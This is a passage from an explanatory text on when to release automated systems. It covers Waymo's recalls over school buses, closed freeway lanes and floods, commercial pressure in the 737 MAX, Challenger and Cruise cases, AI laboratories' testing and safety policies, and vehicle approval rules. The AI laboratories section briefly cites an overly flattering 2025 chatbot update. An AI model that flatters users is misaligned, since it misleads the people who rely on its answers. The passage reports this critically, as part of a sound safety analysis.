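A single injury does not necessarily mean that the prediction was wrong, because one crash is compatible with a very good overall record. NHTSA reports that in January 2026 a Waymo car hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica. Waymo said the injuries were minor. Investigators still have reason to ask whether the car was driving carefully enough near a school at drop-off time, since a stop rule is meant to prompt that kind of question before the cause is clear.

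Each update needs its own release decision. Waymo applies the same analysis to safety-relevant software updates, new areas and new vehicles. In the hospital, the robots' new response to losing the network affects how they move, so it requires repeating the drills and starting with another small stage.

### Stopped school buses

Among Waymo's recalls, the clearest example of failed predictions began with a software release dated 20 August 2025, which changed how the system predicted other road users' behaviour. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains that Waymo's cars already had a feature to keep them out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. With the new predictions, the software sometimes determined that a car stopped for a school bus was blocking the bus, and the car drove on while the bus's red lights were flashing or its stop arm was out.

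Nothing had broken, and each part had a reasonable purpose. An engineer reviewing only the changed part might have looked for bad traffic predictions rather than a car leaving a stopped bus.

The phased rollout did not reveal the fault in time. Waymo deployed the release broadly in mid-September, and the first known case happened on 22 September. The early stages may have included too few encounters with loading school buses, because a car rarely meets one. A cap on total miles does not guarantee enough experience of a rare situation. Before expanding the rollout, a company can also require a minimum number of encounters with each important hazard, on a test track if necessary.

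Monitoring detected the September case, and engineers found the cause in October while investigating a rise in such events. Waymo decided on an urgent fix on 30 October and installed it in stages between 5 and 17 November, eight weeks after the first known case. At NHTSA's figure of about two million miles a week, the fleet drove roughly 16 million miles in that time.

In a letter published by NHTSA, the Austin school district counted 19 times that Waymo cars had illegally passed its school buses since the start of the school year. Five of these happened after Waymo wrote to the district on 5 November to reassure it about software updates. Some of those five may have involved cars that had not yet received the fix. In one of the 19 cases, a car passed a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road.

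On 2 December, the Safety Board decided to conduct a recall after reviewing information that included how often human drivers pass school buses illegally. By then every car had the new software. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that Waymo believed its fixes were sufficient and declined a request from Texas authorities to suspend service in school districts.

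On 12 January 2026 another Waymo car stopped for a school bus in Austin. According to NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car sent a query to a remote assistant about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past. The recall had dealt with one cause of the hazard, but a mistaken human answer could produce the same result. A release condition should therefore cover the hazard itself, including what remote staff do, and not only the fault that engineers have just repaired.

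*Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (Ekbatani, 2026) reports that by mid-January the district had counted 24 violations and was again asking Waymo to stop driving on school-day mornings and afternoons. *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that most of the violations in NHTSA's newer investigation happened after Waymo said it had deployed the remedy.

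There is a reasonable argument for Waymo's refusal to pause. None of the cases covered by the recall involved a collision, and human drivers pass school buses too. In the January incident, five other vehicles also passed the bus. Waymo's own crash figures imply about three additional injury crashes for every million passenger miles shifted from Waymo to human drivers.

Waymo would have done better to pause service at school-bus times once violations continued after the fix. The pause would have affected only a few hours a day and would have worked whether or not the engineers understood every cause. Waymo could have kept the rest of its service running while it collected enough school-bus encounters on closed roads to test the repair.

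### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo did use restrictions on freeways. The trouble was what happened after it lifted them:

| Dates in 2026 | What happened | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | In six incidents in Phoenix, cars drove past closure signs into construction zones | Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved its handling of closures |
| 18 May | Seven cars in the Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction | Waymo restricted freeway driving again and later decided on a recall |
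| 25 June | Waymo had started installing new software on 16 June | It began to resume freeway driving |
| 1 October to 9 November | Eleven more incidents in closed lanes | California banned Waymo from freeways, Waymo stopped using them nationwide, and a second recall followed |

The first three rows come from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), and the autumn count comes from Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026). In May, some cars failed to recognise a construction zone or gave more weight to avoiding other hazards. The June software was supposed to correct both problems and slow the car if it might be in a construction zone.

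Thirteen incidents before the repair and eleven after it do not show how well the repair worked, because the fleet was larger in the autumn and the comparison also depends on how many freeway miles it drove and how many closures it encountered. If the number of closures had tripled, for example, the rate of incidents per closure would have fallen by more than half. That might be a real improvement, but cars would still be driving into places where people work.

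A strict stop rule would have made this comparison unnecessary. If Waymo had resumed freeway driving on condition that a single entry into a closed lane would suspend it, the October incidents would have ended the trial before the three on 9 November. The state's ban took effect two days later. Potter reports that Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents". Each entry was a hazard, even though the cars did not hit or injure anyone.

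The second recall covers 4,488 vehicles, and Waymo has not yet found a final remedy. Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that the company is working with California officials to resume freeway service. It continues to test there with specialists behind the wheel, so it can collect evidence without relying on the software alone.

### Flooded roads

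On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) records that the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed, and drove in. CultureMap San Antonio's *Waymo reboots San Antonio robotaxis after April flooding incident* (2026) reports that the flood swept the car away. The system had detected the hazard, but its response was wrong for a fast road.

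Waymo restricted the operating domain the same day, using weather controls and new maps to keep cars away from faster roads when flooding was more likely. Four days later, it decided to recall 3,791 vehicles. The restriction was a good choice because Waymo could apply it before it had a permanent repair. But heavy rain stranded another car in Atlanta in May, so the restriction was still too narrow or too dependent on the forecast.

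Waymo did not resume passenger service in San Antonio until September. By then it had updated its flood detection and weather alerts and had driven the cars there without customers for a few weeks.

The next test was a storm that flooded parts of San Francisco on 18 November. *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* (Barmann, 2026) describes a car that stopped in front of the water and blocked one of the few passable lanes. *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding* (CBS News, 2026) reports that Waymo suspended service in the area that day.

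Stopping was much better than driving into deep water, but it created another hazard. The requirement needs to cover both hazards, for example by making the car stop before the flood and then leave by a safe route. If the car can't do that, the company should suspend service before the streets flood, because a car already in traffic may have nowhere to go.

### Power cuts and emergency crews

Some failures appear only when many cars are in the same place, as happened during San Francisco's power cut in December 2025. Koopman and Widen had warned about this kind of event. According to eWeek's *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall*, Waymo had to take cars off the road because they could not operate properly without working traffic signals.

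A target for stops per mile is not enough to control the hazard of many cars stopping at once. A hundred cars that stop on different days might each delay a few people, but if they all stop in the same hour, they can close a district to fire engines. The release decision therefore needs to limit how many cars may operate in one area during a power cut, and to include a plan for removing them that doesn't depend on every car getting help at once.

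Emergency workers can also change the rules of the road, and a car has to follow those changes. In early November 2026, a Waymo car tried to pass police who were slowing freeway traffic, and an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down. Claims Journal describes another case in which a car followed an officer's directions at an intersection, lost sight of the officer behind an obstruction, and then had a collision. Waymo completed a software update for this problem on 6 November and later issued a recall.

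The second case shows the need to test interruptions as well as instructions. A car might pass every test with an officer in clear view and still fail to respond correctly when a van drives between them. A robot in the hospital could have the same problem if it receives an emergency alarm and then loses the network before clearing the corridor.

The restricted launch can reveal some of these problems, but with only five robots it can't reproduce a queue of 40. Before approving the full fleet, the hospital should put all 40 on the wards during a quiet period, with staff ready to move them. It should then send an emergency alarm and switch off the network while the robots are still getting out of the way.

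## How commercial pressure changes the criterion applied

The hospital has approved five robots for a service corridor. Suppose its director has told a local newspaper that all 40 will be at work by 1 March, and that the manufacturer will receive $2 million when they are. Neither fact changes how likely a robot is to block a cardiac arrest team. But if the robots fail a drill in late February, the people in charge will have strong reasons to call the failure minor and to ask the emergency teams to prove that it is serious.

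### Dates, rivals and money

Safety tests come late in most projects, so delays in earlier stages reduce the time left for them, even if nobody decides that safety matters less. If a manufacturer plans ten months of development and two months of testing, and development runs six weeks late, keeping to the announced date leaves less than three weeks for the tests.

Managers of Boeing's 737 MAX programme kept a clock in their conference room that counted down to powering on the aircraft in the factory and to its first flight, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). An aircraft can reach both of these functional milestones on time with a dangerous fault in its software. After the first flight, Boeing gave the chief project engineer restricted stock options to thank him for keeping to the schedule.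 The reward showed everyone who knew about it that Boeing valued meeting the schedule, though it doesn't prove that he would have decided anything differently without it.

Competition makes delaying a release more expensive for the manufacturer. Boeing was competing with Airbus's new A320neo, and an airline that orders from Airbus may not buy another aircraft for years. But that airline still gets a new aircraft, so society loses much less from the delay than Boeing does.

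A company that is short of cash may fail if it misses a deadline. Suppose a start-up can launch now, with a 10% chance of a crash that would ruin it, or finish its tests first, with a 40% chance that its investors withdraw. Launching now is better for its owners, even though it puts lives at risk and the delay does not.

### Who pays for the harm

In the earlier example of when to stop testing, each day of testing cost 10 units. A company that ignored injuries released its software on day 18, and one that counted their full cost released it on day 79. Now suppose a rival is about to launch, so each day of waiting also loses 100 units of sales. The table shows the cheapest release date and the chance that a dangerous fault remains.

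| Share of injury costs the company pays | No sales lost by waiting | 100 units of sales lost per day |
|---|---|---|
| None | Day 18 (33%) | Day 0 (63%) |
| A tenth | Day 40 (12%) | Day 0 (63%) |
| Half | Day 66 (4%) | Day 18 (33%) |
| All | Day 79 (2%) | Day 31 (19%) |

With a rival close behind, a company that pays a tenth of the injury costs does no testing, because even the first day of testing would cost it more than it saves. A company that pays all the injury costs still releases 48 days earlier than it would without the rival. Releasing earlier might be right if customers urgently need the product, but not if the lost sales would go to an equally good competitor.

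The people an automated system injures are often not customers, so they can't punish the company by taking their business elsewhere. Elaine Herzberg had no contract with Uber when one of its test cars killed her in Tempe. Pedestrians can't choose which company's cars drive past them, the way a passenger might choose a robotaxi company for its safety record.

### Selling first and patching later

A company that can repair its product after the sale has less reason to finish it before release. *Sell First, Fix Later*, a 2006 paper by Ashish Arora, Jonathan Caulkins and Rahul Telang, models this choice for software. Its central point is that a patch has a fixed cost. Replacing a $100 part in a million cars costs $100 million, but a software update that costs $1 million to write costs about the same whether it goes to a thousand cars or a million. A larger future market therefore makes it more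 attractive to release a buggy product early and repair it later.

Releasing software earlier, with more bugs, isn't always bad for customers. In a model by Arora and colleagues, a monopolist releases its software later, and with fewer bugs, than would be best for society. In an early version of the paper, which adds a competitor, they find that the firm offering customers more value launches earlier than a monopolist would, with more bugs, but also invests more in patches. Its customers use the product sooner and receive better support afterwards.

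A patch can't undo an injury, and it may not work, as Waymo found with its patches for stopped school buses and closed freeway lanes. Easy updates are still valuable for safety, since a company can correct a known fault in every car within days. But it is a mistake to accept a serious hazard today because a patch may fix it later.

### Drifting towards the limit

Commercial pressure can change the release criterion without anyone making a reckless decision. Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, describes daily work as movement within three boundaries: bankruptcy, unbearable workload, and the limit of acceptable performance, beyond which an accident may follow. Managers push for efficiency and staff look for easier ways to do their jobs, so both move the work away from the first two boundaries and towards the third.

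Staff often can't see that limit, because a well-designed system has several safeguards and losing one has no immediate effect. Suppose the hospital has three independent safeguards against the same accident, each of which fails once in 100 times, and they are needed 1,000 times a year. An accident would then happen about once in 1,000 years. If staff stop using one safeguard because it slows the robots down, an accident would happen about once in ten years. There is still a 90% chance that the first year passes without an accident, which would make the shortcut seem like a good decision.

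Rasmussen applies this to the ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge in Belgium in 1987, killing 193 people. Those responsible for the ship's design, cargo, passengers and timetable had each tried to save money or time in their own area. Together they had used up the margin of safety, but none of them could see how their decisions combined. He argues that preventing the final mistake would probably only have delayed the accident until somebody made another one.

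*Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* turns Rasmussen's theory into a computer simulation, in which pressure to improve performance produces the drift he described. The simulation shows that the theory is consistent, but it doesn't establish that real companies behave this way. The main evidence about real companies comes from accident inquiries, which examine only organisations where something went wrong. Many others may have faced the same pressure and kept their safeguards.

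### Challenger and the burden of proof

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch Challenger the next morning. The forecast for launch time was 26°F. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints in the boosters. On the coldest previous launch, when the rings were at 53°F, hot gas had blown past some of them. The engineers feared that colder rubber would be stiffer and seal too slowly.

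The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* records that Lawrence Mulloy, NASA's manager for the boosters, rejected the engineers' reasoning. His colleague George Hardy said he was appalled by it but would not launch against Thiokol's advice. Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to confer and took about thirty. One of them told Bob Lund, the vice president of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Thiokol then recommended the launch, and all seven astronauts died.

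Lund later explained that Thiokol had always had to prove to NASA that it was ready to fly, but that evening the engineers were trying to prove that the boosters would fail. "We couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work," he testified. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Commission, pointed out that such proof was impossible, because five of the seals held even on that flight.

When there is little evidence, the outcome depends on who has the burden of proof. The hospital's robots made their first 600 crossings without harmful contact, but a robot that hit a patient once in every 5,000 crossings, eight times the hospital's limit, would have an 89% chance of doing the same. Under the hospital's rule, the hazard therefore stays open. If the nurses had to prove that the robots were dangerous, the robots would pass on the same evidence.

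Mulloy objected that the launch rules set no temperature limit for the joints, that the shuttle had flown 24 times under those rules, and that Thiokol was proposing a new rule on the eve of a launch. None of the 24 flights had been this cold, so the existing rules had never covered the situation. People should be suspicious of criteria that change at the last minute, but a change that makes a launch harder is much less suspicious than one that makes it easier, because the pressure is usually to launch.

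Over several years, NASA had come to treat the hazard as less important. Since 1982, it had officially listed the joint as a part with no backup, whose failure could destroy the shuttle. After an O-ring eroded badly in 1985, NASA placed a constraint on further launches, but Mulloy waived it six times in a row. The officials in charge of the launch didn't know about the constraint or the waivers. Staff had also stopped classifying erosion as an anomaly, so reports of it no longer reached those officials. The Rogers Commission concluded that managers had first failed to recognise the problem, then failed to fix it, and finally treated it as an acceptable risk.

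NASA was not a business, but it was under pressure to fly more often. In 1985 it planned to reach 24 flights a year by 1990, although the Rogers Commission found that the nine flights it made in 1985 had already strained its resources. The House Committee on Science and Technology accepted that Congress had contributed to the pressure. The pressure on Thiokol was commercial, since the Commission found that its managers had reversed their advice "to accommodate a major customer".

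### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and tended to push its nose up in some conditions. To correct this, Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. MCAS relied on one of the two sensors that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. On 29 October 2018 and 10 March 2019, a wrong sensor reading made MCAS push the nose down repeatedly until the aircraft crashed. The crashes killed 346 people.

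Boeing had promised airlines that pilots who flew the previous 737 could switch to the MAX without simulator training. The chief project engineer called this a "design objective". A contract with Southwest Airlines required Boeing to cut the price of each aircraft by at least $1 million if the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), required simulator training. Southwest had ordered 200 aircraft and had options on 191 more, so the requirement could have cost Boeing $391 million.

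The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found records of how this goal affected the work:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| November 2012 | In a simulator, a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and called the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes that pilots respond within four seconds |
| February 2013 | An engineer proposed an extra speed indicator. Managers rejected it because of its cost and because it might have led to simulator training |
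| June 2013 | Staff planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system. Their minutes warned that calling it new could mean more certification work and training |
| December 2015 | A Boeing employee authorised to act for the FAA asked whether a single failed sensor could affect MCAS |
| March 2016 | Boeing gave MCAS more power at low speeds. Within hours it asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed without knowing about the change |
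| June 2016 | After a test flight, an engineer asked whether repeated activation was a safety issue. A colleague replied that he didn't think so |

Boeing rated unexpected MCAS activation in normal flight as a "major" hazard, which is less serious than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) explains that "major" meant an unlikely event that could make the aircraft harder to control or increase the crew's workload. Bellamy (2019) reports that, according to Indonesian investigators, Boeing did not analyse the causes of such a failure any further because of this rating. Boeing therefore skipped the analysis most likely to show that the rating was wrong.

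The rating depended on pilots recognising the problem at once. To check this, Boeing moved the tail surface in a simulator as MCAS would have moved it, but did not simulate a failed sensor. On the real flights, the failed sensor also made the captain's control column shake and set off warnings that the speed and altitude readings disagreed. Pilots therefore had to find the cause among several alarms that were absent from the simulator test.

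The two investigations differ on what Boeing did after making MCAS more powerful. The NTSB says that pilots reassessed the hazard in a simulator and left the rating unchanged. The House committee says that Boeing did not re-evaluate the system or analyse what would happen if one or more parts failed. Both accounts could be right, because Boeing could have tested pilots' reactions in a simulator without analysing part failures. The chief project engineer approved the change without knowing that MCAS used only one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a test pilot had needed more than 10 seconds to respond.

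Democratic staff wrote the House report, and its language is harsh, but its main findings rest on Boeing's own emails and minutes. It also identifies causes other than commercial pressure. Boeing's assumptions about pilots followed FAA guidance, so a company without a deadline might have made them too. The training documents are stronger evidence of commercial pressure, because they show staff choosing how to describe a safety-related system based on what that description would cost.

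### Cruise

In August 2023, California allowed Cruise, the robotaxi company owned by General Motors, to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at all hours. Cruise was preparing to operate in several more cities, and General Motors had told investors to expect $1 billion in revenue from it in 2025.

On 2 October 2023, a Cruise car hit a pedestrian whom a human driver had knocked into its path, then dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise tried to play regulators a 45-second video that included the dragging. According to notes by Luu, a software engineer, on the later investigation, internet problems stopped the full video from playing in three meetings, and the Cruise staff there did not mention what the regulators had missed.

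The law firm Quinn Emanuel investigated the robotaxi pedestrian incident for Cruise over three months. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports that the firm found no intention to deceive regulators and blamed poor leadership and misplaced priorities. Cruise's leaders had been "fixated" on correcting press reports that their car had caused the accident. Cruise also published the firm's criticism of an "us versus them" attitude towards officials.

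Cruise had hired the investigators, and their finding about intent now looks too favorable to the company. In November 2024, Cruise admitted in an agreement with federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report to influence an investigation, and it agreed to pay $500,000. It also agreed to pay $1.5 million to NHTSA and $112,500 to a California regulator.

Losing permission to operate did more damage to Cruise than these fines, which were small for a company of its size. California withdrew Cruise's permit, Cruise stopped its cars across the country, and General Motors replaced nearly all of Cruise's managers and laid off almost a quarter of its nearly 4,000 staff (Fortune, 2024). General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on it.

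The Cruise case provides weaker evidence about release criteria than the 737 MAX does. Investigators published no memo showing that Cruise lowered a safety target to expand. Their findings concern what happened after deployment, when Cruise's leaders put protecting the company's reputation ahead of telling regulators about a hazard. This affects later release decisions too, because regulators can't judge whether a fleet should keep running if they don't know what it has done.

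### AI laboratories

Companies that build general-purpose AI models compete over release dates that may be only weeks apart. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had given staff and outside groups only days to test some new models for dangerous abilities, compared with several months for earlier ones. OpenAI said that automated tests had made the work more efficient and that the company balanced speed and thoroughness well.

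That could be true, since a computer can do overnight what once took people weeks. But one person who had tested GPT-4, released in 2023, told the newspaper that some dangerous abilities weren't discovered until two months into testing. A few days of automated tests can check for known abilities but are much less likely to reveal one that nobody has thought of. The testers were anonymous, and the article doesn't show that OpenAI missed anything as a result.

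In the same month, OpenAI published new safety rules. Under one clause, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements if another company releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to confirm first that the risks had changed, to announce the adjustment publicly, to make sure that it did not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, and to remain more protective than the other company. The reasoning is that if a dangerous ability is already available elsewhere, holding back a similar model prevents little harm.

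Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI staff, went further in February 2026. It dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace of development, and the careful ones would lose the ability to do useful safety research. It kept some other unilateral commitments, promised regular public reports on risk, and listed stronger measures that it thought the whole industry should adopt.

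Both companies have a point about how little one developer can achieve alone. If five companies are building similar models and one stops for six months, the public may be barely safer. But all five can use this argument, and even if each is right, together they create a risk that none would accept if it could make the others stop too. The argument also changes the criterion from "is this model safe enough?" to "is it safer than what our rivals would release?", and a model can meet the second criterion without being safe enough.

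OpenAI's conditions do restrain it, especially the promise to announce any adjustment. But the company itself decides whether a rival's safeguards are comparable, at the time when it has the most to gain from finding that they are not. An outside body would be a better judge. The argument for matching rivals is strongest for harms that any available model could cause, and much weaker for harms specific to one product. For instance, the existence of other chatbots did not make OpenAI's overly flattering 2025 chatbot update any safer.

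### When business interests favour safety

A company that understands its own risks and expects to be in business for decades has strong financial reasons to be careful. Cruise's collapse is a warning to other robotaxi companies, because a single crash, followed by a misleading account of it, destroyed an investment of billions of dollars. Boeing also lost far more than the $391 million it might have owed Southwest. Regulators had kept the 737 MAX on the ground for 18 months by the time the House committee reported.

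These reasons are weakest when an accident is unlikely in the near future. Suppose an early launch earns a company $50 million but carries a 1% chance of a disaster costing $10 billion. The expected loss is $100 million, so the company should wait. But 99 out of 100 managers who launch early can point to a $50 million success, and many will have changed jobs before any disaster happens. A small company worth only $200 million can't lose more than that, so its expected loss is $2 million, and it will launch early for the $50 million gain.

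Delaying a release can also lead to deaths, as Kalra and Groves argue for automated vehicles. A deadline may be useful if it stops a team from polishing a product that is already safe enough. So the aim should be to keep launch pressure from determining which evidence counts, not to remove all such pressure.

A company can delay a launch to complete its safety case even when the delay hurts it commercially. Aurora, the driverless truck company, faced competition and had investors to satisfy. It had planned to start driverless deliveries in Texas by the end of 2024, but in October of that year it moved the launch to April 2025. It completed its safety case that April and then began driving between Dallas and Houston with no one at the wheel.

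Less than three weeks after announcing the launch of its driverless trucks, Aurora put an observer back in the driver's seat. Paccar, which built the truck, had asked for one because the truck contained prototype parts. Aurora said the observer was not necessary for safety and would not drive. Outsiders can't tell who was right because they can't read the safety case. But the disagreement shows the value of involving a company that has its own reputation at stake and gains less from an early launch.

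### How large is the effect?

Accident inquiries show how pressure can cause harm, but not how often it does. In a 2016 survey of Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA, who were checking the 737 MAX at the time, 39% of respondents said they perceived "undue pressure" and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The survey measured perceptions, so it doesn't show how many decisions changed, and people with complaints may have been more likely to respond.

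Drug approvals provide a closer test. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Daniel Carpenter and colleagues, 2008) studied American medicines after a law set deadlines for the drug regulator's reviews. Drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline had about five times the odds of later being withdrawn for safety reasons as drugs approved at other times. The estimate is very uncertain because withdrawals are rare, and the regulator's staff disputed some of the data. Difficult drugs may also take longer to review, so the deadline may not explain the whole difference.

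*Earnings expectations and employee safety* (Judson Caskey and Bugra Ozel, 2017) examined ordinary workplaces. American firms that met or only just beat analysts' profit forecasts had injury rates 5% to 15% higher than other firms. Some managers probably cut safety spending or increased workloads to reach the forecast. An effect of this size matters across an economy, but it would be very hard to detect within one company, where injuries vary by more than that from year to year by chance.

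The two studies make it reasonable to believe that deadlines and financial targets reduce safety on average. Neither concerns the launch of an automated system, and the hospital can't use them to work out how much riskier its 1 March date makes the robots.

### What counters the pressure

Setting criteria in advance takes little effort and makes later changes visible, but the Challenger accident shows that it isn't enough. NASA had a written constraint on launching, and one manager could waive it repeatedly without telling the people in charge. The commission that investigated the accident found that no system required all levels of management to consider such waivers. A useful rule is that anyone can tighten a criterion at any time, but only the most senior decision-maker can relax one, in writing, after hearing from the people who object.

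There is better evidence for giving someone independent power to stop a launch, because nearly every inquiry found that power missing. The power must also work in practice. Boeing's authorised employees were supposed to represent the FAA, but Boeing paid them and decided their careers. At least four of them knew about the test pilot's 10-second response, and the House committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. FAA managers also overruled their own experts in Boeing's favour on other safety questions. An independent reviewer therefore needs a separate employer or budget, full access to the evidence, and authority to make decisions that managers can't quietly reverse.

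Even good reforms can lose their effect over time. After the Challenger accident, the Rogers Commission called for a flight rate that matched NASA's resources, according to NASA's *Implementation of the Recommendations*. Seventeen years later, the shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth, killing another seven astronauts. The investigation board again found schedule pressure and a safety organisation that lacked independence. NASA managers had received a screen saver that counted down to the deadline for a part of the space station.

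There is little direct evidence on the effects of separating pay from launch dates, but it is still worth doing because it costs almost nothing and removes an obvious conflict of interest. Companies should be careful about what they reward instead. A bonus for having few injuries, for example, may persuade staff not to report them. A bonus for finishing a test on time, the same whether the product passes or fails, gives staff no reason to hide a bad result.

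Liability directly changes the company's calculation. In the table above, making the company pay half the cost of injuries instead of a tenth cuts the chance of releasing a dangerous fault from 12% to 4% when no rival is close. With a rival close, the chance falls from 63% to 33%, which is still very high. Liability also works badly when a company can't afford to pay, when victims can't prove what went wrong, or when the harm comes years later. Compulsory insurance can help when the company can't afford to pay, because an insurer liable for accidents will want to see the evidence before the launch. But liability can also encourage secrecy, so the penalties for concealing an accident need to be heavy, well above the $500,000 that Cruise paid.

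Protected reporting addresses a different problem, which is that the people who know about a hazard are often junior. In an internal FAA survey, 34% of respondents said fear of retribution was one reason employees don't report safety issues. Protection from dismissal would help them, but Thiokol's engineers did speak up, and so did Ed Pierson, a senior supervisor at the factory that built the 737 MAX. In June 2018 he wrote to the manager in charge that he was hesitant about putting his family on a Boeing aircraft, and he got a meeting five weeks later. Pierson testified that when he said the military would stop work over such problems, the manager replied that the military wasn't a profit-making organisation. A report therefore has to reach somebody who can stop the work and must answer in writing.

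Rasmussen doubts that safety culture campaigns can hold back commercial pressure for long, because they work only while somebody keeps up the effort. He also warns that people tend to use up an extra margin of safety once they notice it. He thinks it is more promising to show people where the limit of safe operation lies and let them practise working near it. In the hospital, a screen could show how many safeguards are working on each route, so that switching one off would have a visible effect the same day.

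The hospital should also rewrite its contract. It could pay the manufacturer half of the $2 million when the robots meet their functional targets and the rest when the emergency drills and test alarms are complete, whatever the results. The director should withdraw the 1 March date and publish the conditions for the full launch instead. The head of the emergency team, who gains nothing from an early launch, should be able to stop the robots without asking the director first.

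## Outside approval of automated vehicles

A government is usually the outside party that can stop the launch of an automated vehicle. Some governments require developers to get permission before the first driverless trip. Under American federal law, developers can launch first, and the regulator intervenes if something goes wrong.

| | UN Regulation | Britain's pilot scheme | US federal law |
|---|---|---|---|
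| Who decides on the launch | A national approval authority | Two national agencies, with a local veto over taxi-like services in England | The manufacturer |
| Criterion | No unreasonable risk; at least as safe as a competent human driver | No unreasonable risk; at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver | Ordinary vehicle standards, with none yet for automated driving |
| Who sees the safety case | The approval authority | The national agencies | Nobody outside the company, unless the regulator asks |
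| After launch | The manufacturer monitors its vehicles and reports to the authority | The company reports incidents, and an agency can suspend its permit | Crash reports, investigations and recalls |

### The UN rules of June 2026

In June 2026 the vehicle forum of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), which has members well beyond Europe, adopted two sets of rules for automated driving. UN News lists Canada, China, the European Union, Japan, Britain and the United States among the supporters. The two sets have much the same requirements for manufacturers but differ in legal force.

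UN Regulation No. 185 belongs to a 1958 agreement on vehicle approval. When an authority in one country approves a type of vehicle, the other countries that apply the Regulation accept that approval. According to UNECE (2026), the Regulation covers cars, buses, trucks and some light vehicles.

The other text is a global technical regulation under a 1998 agreement, which the United States has joined. According to the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, each country decides through its own procedures whether to put any of it into national law, and may keep stricter rules. Sidley thinks the United States almost certainly won't adopt the text. UNECE's *ADS* (2026) records that a Chinese representative told the forum that China's national regulation follows the draft but adds more detailed provisions.

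Both texts require four main things of the manufacturer. It must have an audited safety management system, meaning procedures for controlling risk from development until the vehicles leave service. It must write a safety case. It must provide evidence from simulation, test tracks and real roads, and show that the simulations are credible. After launch, it must monitor the vehicles and report safety problems. Authorities can ask for demonstrations or extra tests if they doubt the evidence.

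The ADS regulations set few fixed pass marks. According to UNECE's *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026), Japan's representative, who helped lead the drafting, told the forum that the rules rely more on the management system, the safety case and reporting than on strict tests. One clause of the draft requires that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision". No number of test miles can settle whether a car meets that requirement, so someone at the approval authority has to judge the safety case.

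This is probably the right approach for a technology that changes so quickly. The global text took about ten years to draft, and a list of tests from 2016 would have missed many of the failures robotaxis have since had. But two authorities can judge the same safety case differently, and a manufacturer can apply to the one it expects to be more lenient. When Switzerland asked whether the draft's provisions on the competence of authorities also applied to those that receive another country's approval, Britain's representative replied that they applied only to the authority that grants it. The quality of the check therefore depends on one authority, even if the cars drive in many countries. UNECE is preparing guidance with worked examples, which should narrow the differences.

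The definitions also affect what a safety case has to cover. In May an expert from the group Sentient Futures proposed counting animals as road users. UNECE's *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) notes that the draft already listed animal behaviour among the things a car may have to handle, and that some experts asked whether cars would have to respond to insects. The experts put off the question until after the vote.

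### British permits

Britain passed its Automated Vehicles Act in 2024, but most of it will not take effect until the second half of 2027. The government brought the part on passenger permits into force on 15 May 2026 to let small driverless services start sooner.

The Department for Transport's *Self-driving vehicle pilot scheme* (2026) sets out three approvals that a driverless taxi needs during this pilot period. The vehicle needs a special order exempting it from rules it can't meet, such as the ban on leaving a vehicle unattended. It also needs a place on the government's list of vehicles that can safely drive themselves. The company needs a permit to carry passengers.

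The Vehicle Certification Agency assesses the car, including its safety case. Officials also visit the operator to see whether staff follow the written procedures for handling problems during journeys. Staff who help the cars remotely may only give advice, and the company has to show that the connection is fast and reliable enough. If one of the suggested assessment methods doesn't suit a vehicle, the company can propose another and explain why it is equivalent.

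A different body, the Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency (DVSA), decides on the passenger permit. It consults the police, the other emergency services and the authorities that manage the roads. In England, it also needs consent from the area's taxi licensing authority, which in London is Transport for London (TfL). According to the Department for Transport's *Automated passenger service permits* (2026), the licensing authority has six weeks to consent or refuse. If it doesn't answer, or refuses without written reasons, the law treats it as having consented. It can negotiate changes to the service before the formal request arrives but not afterwards.

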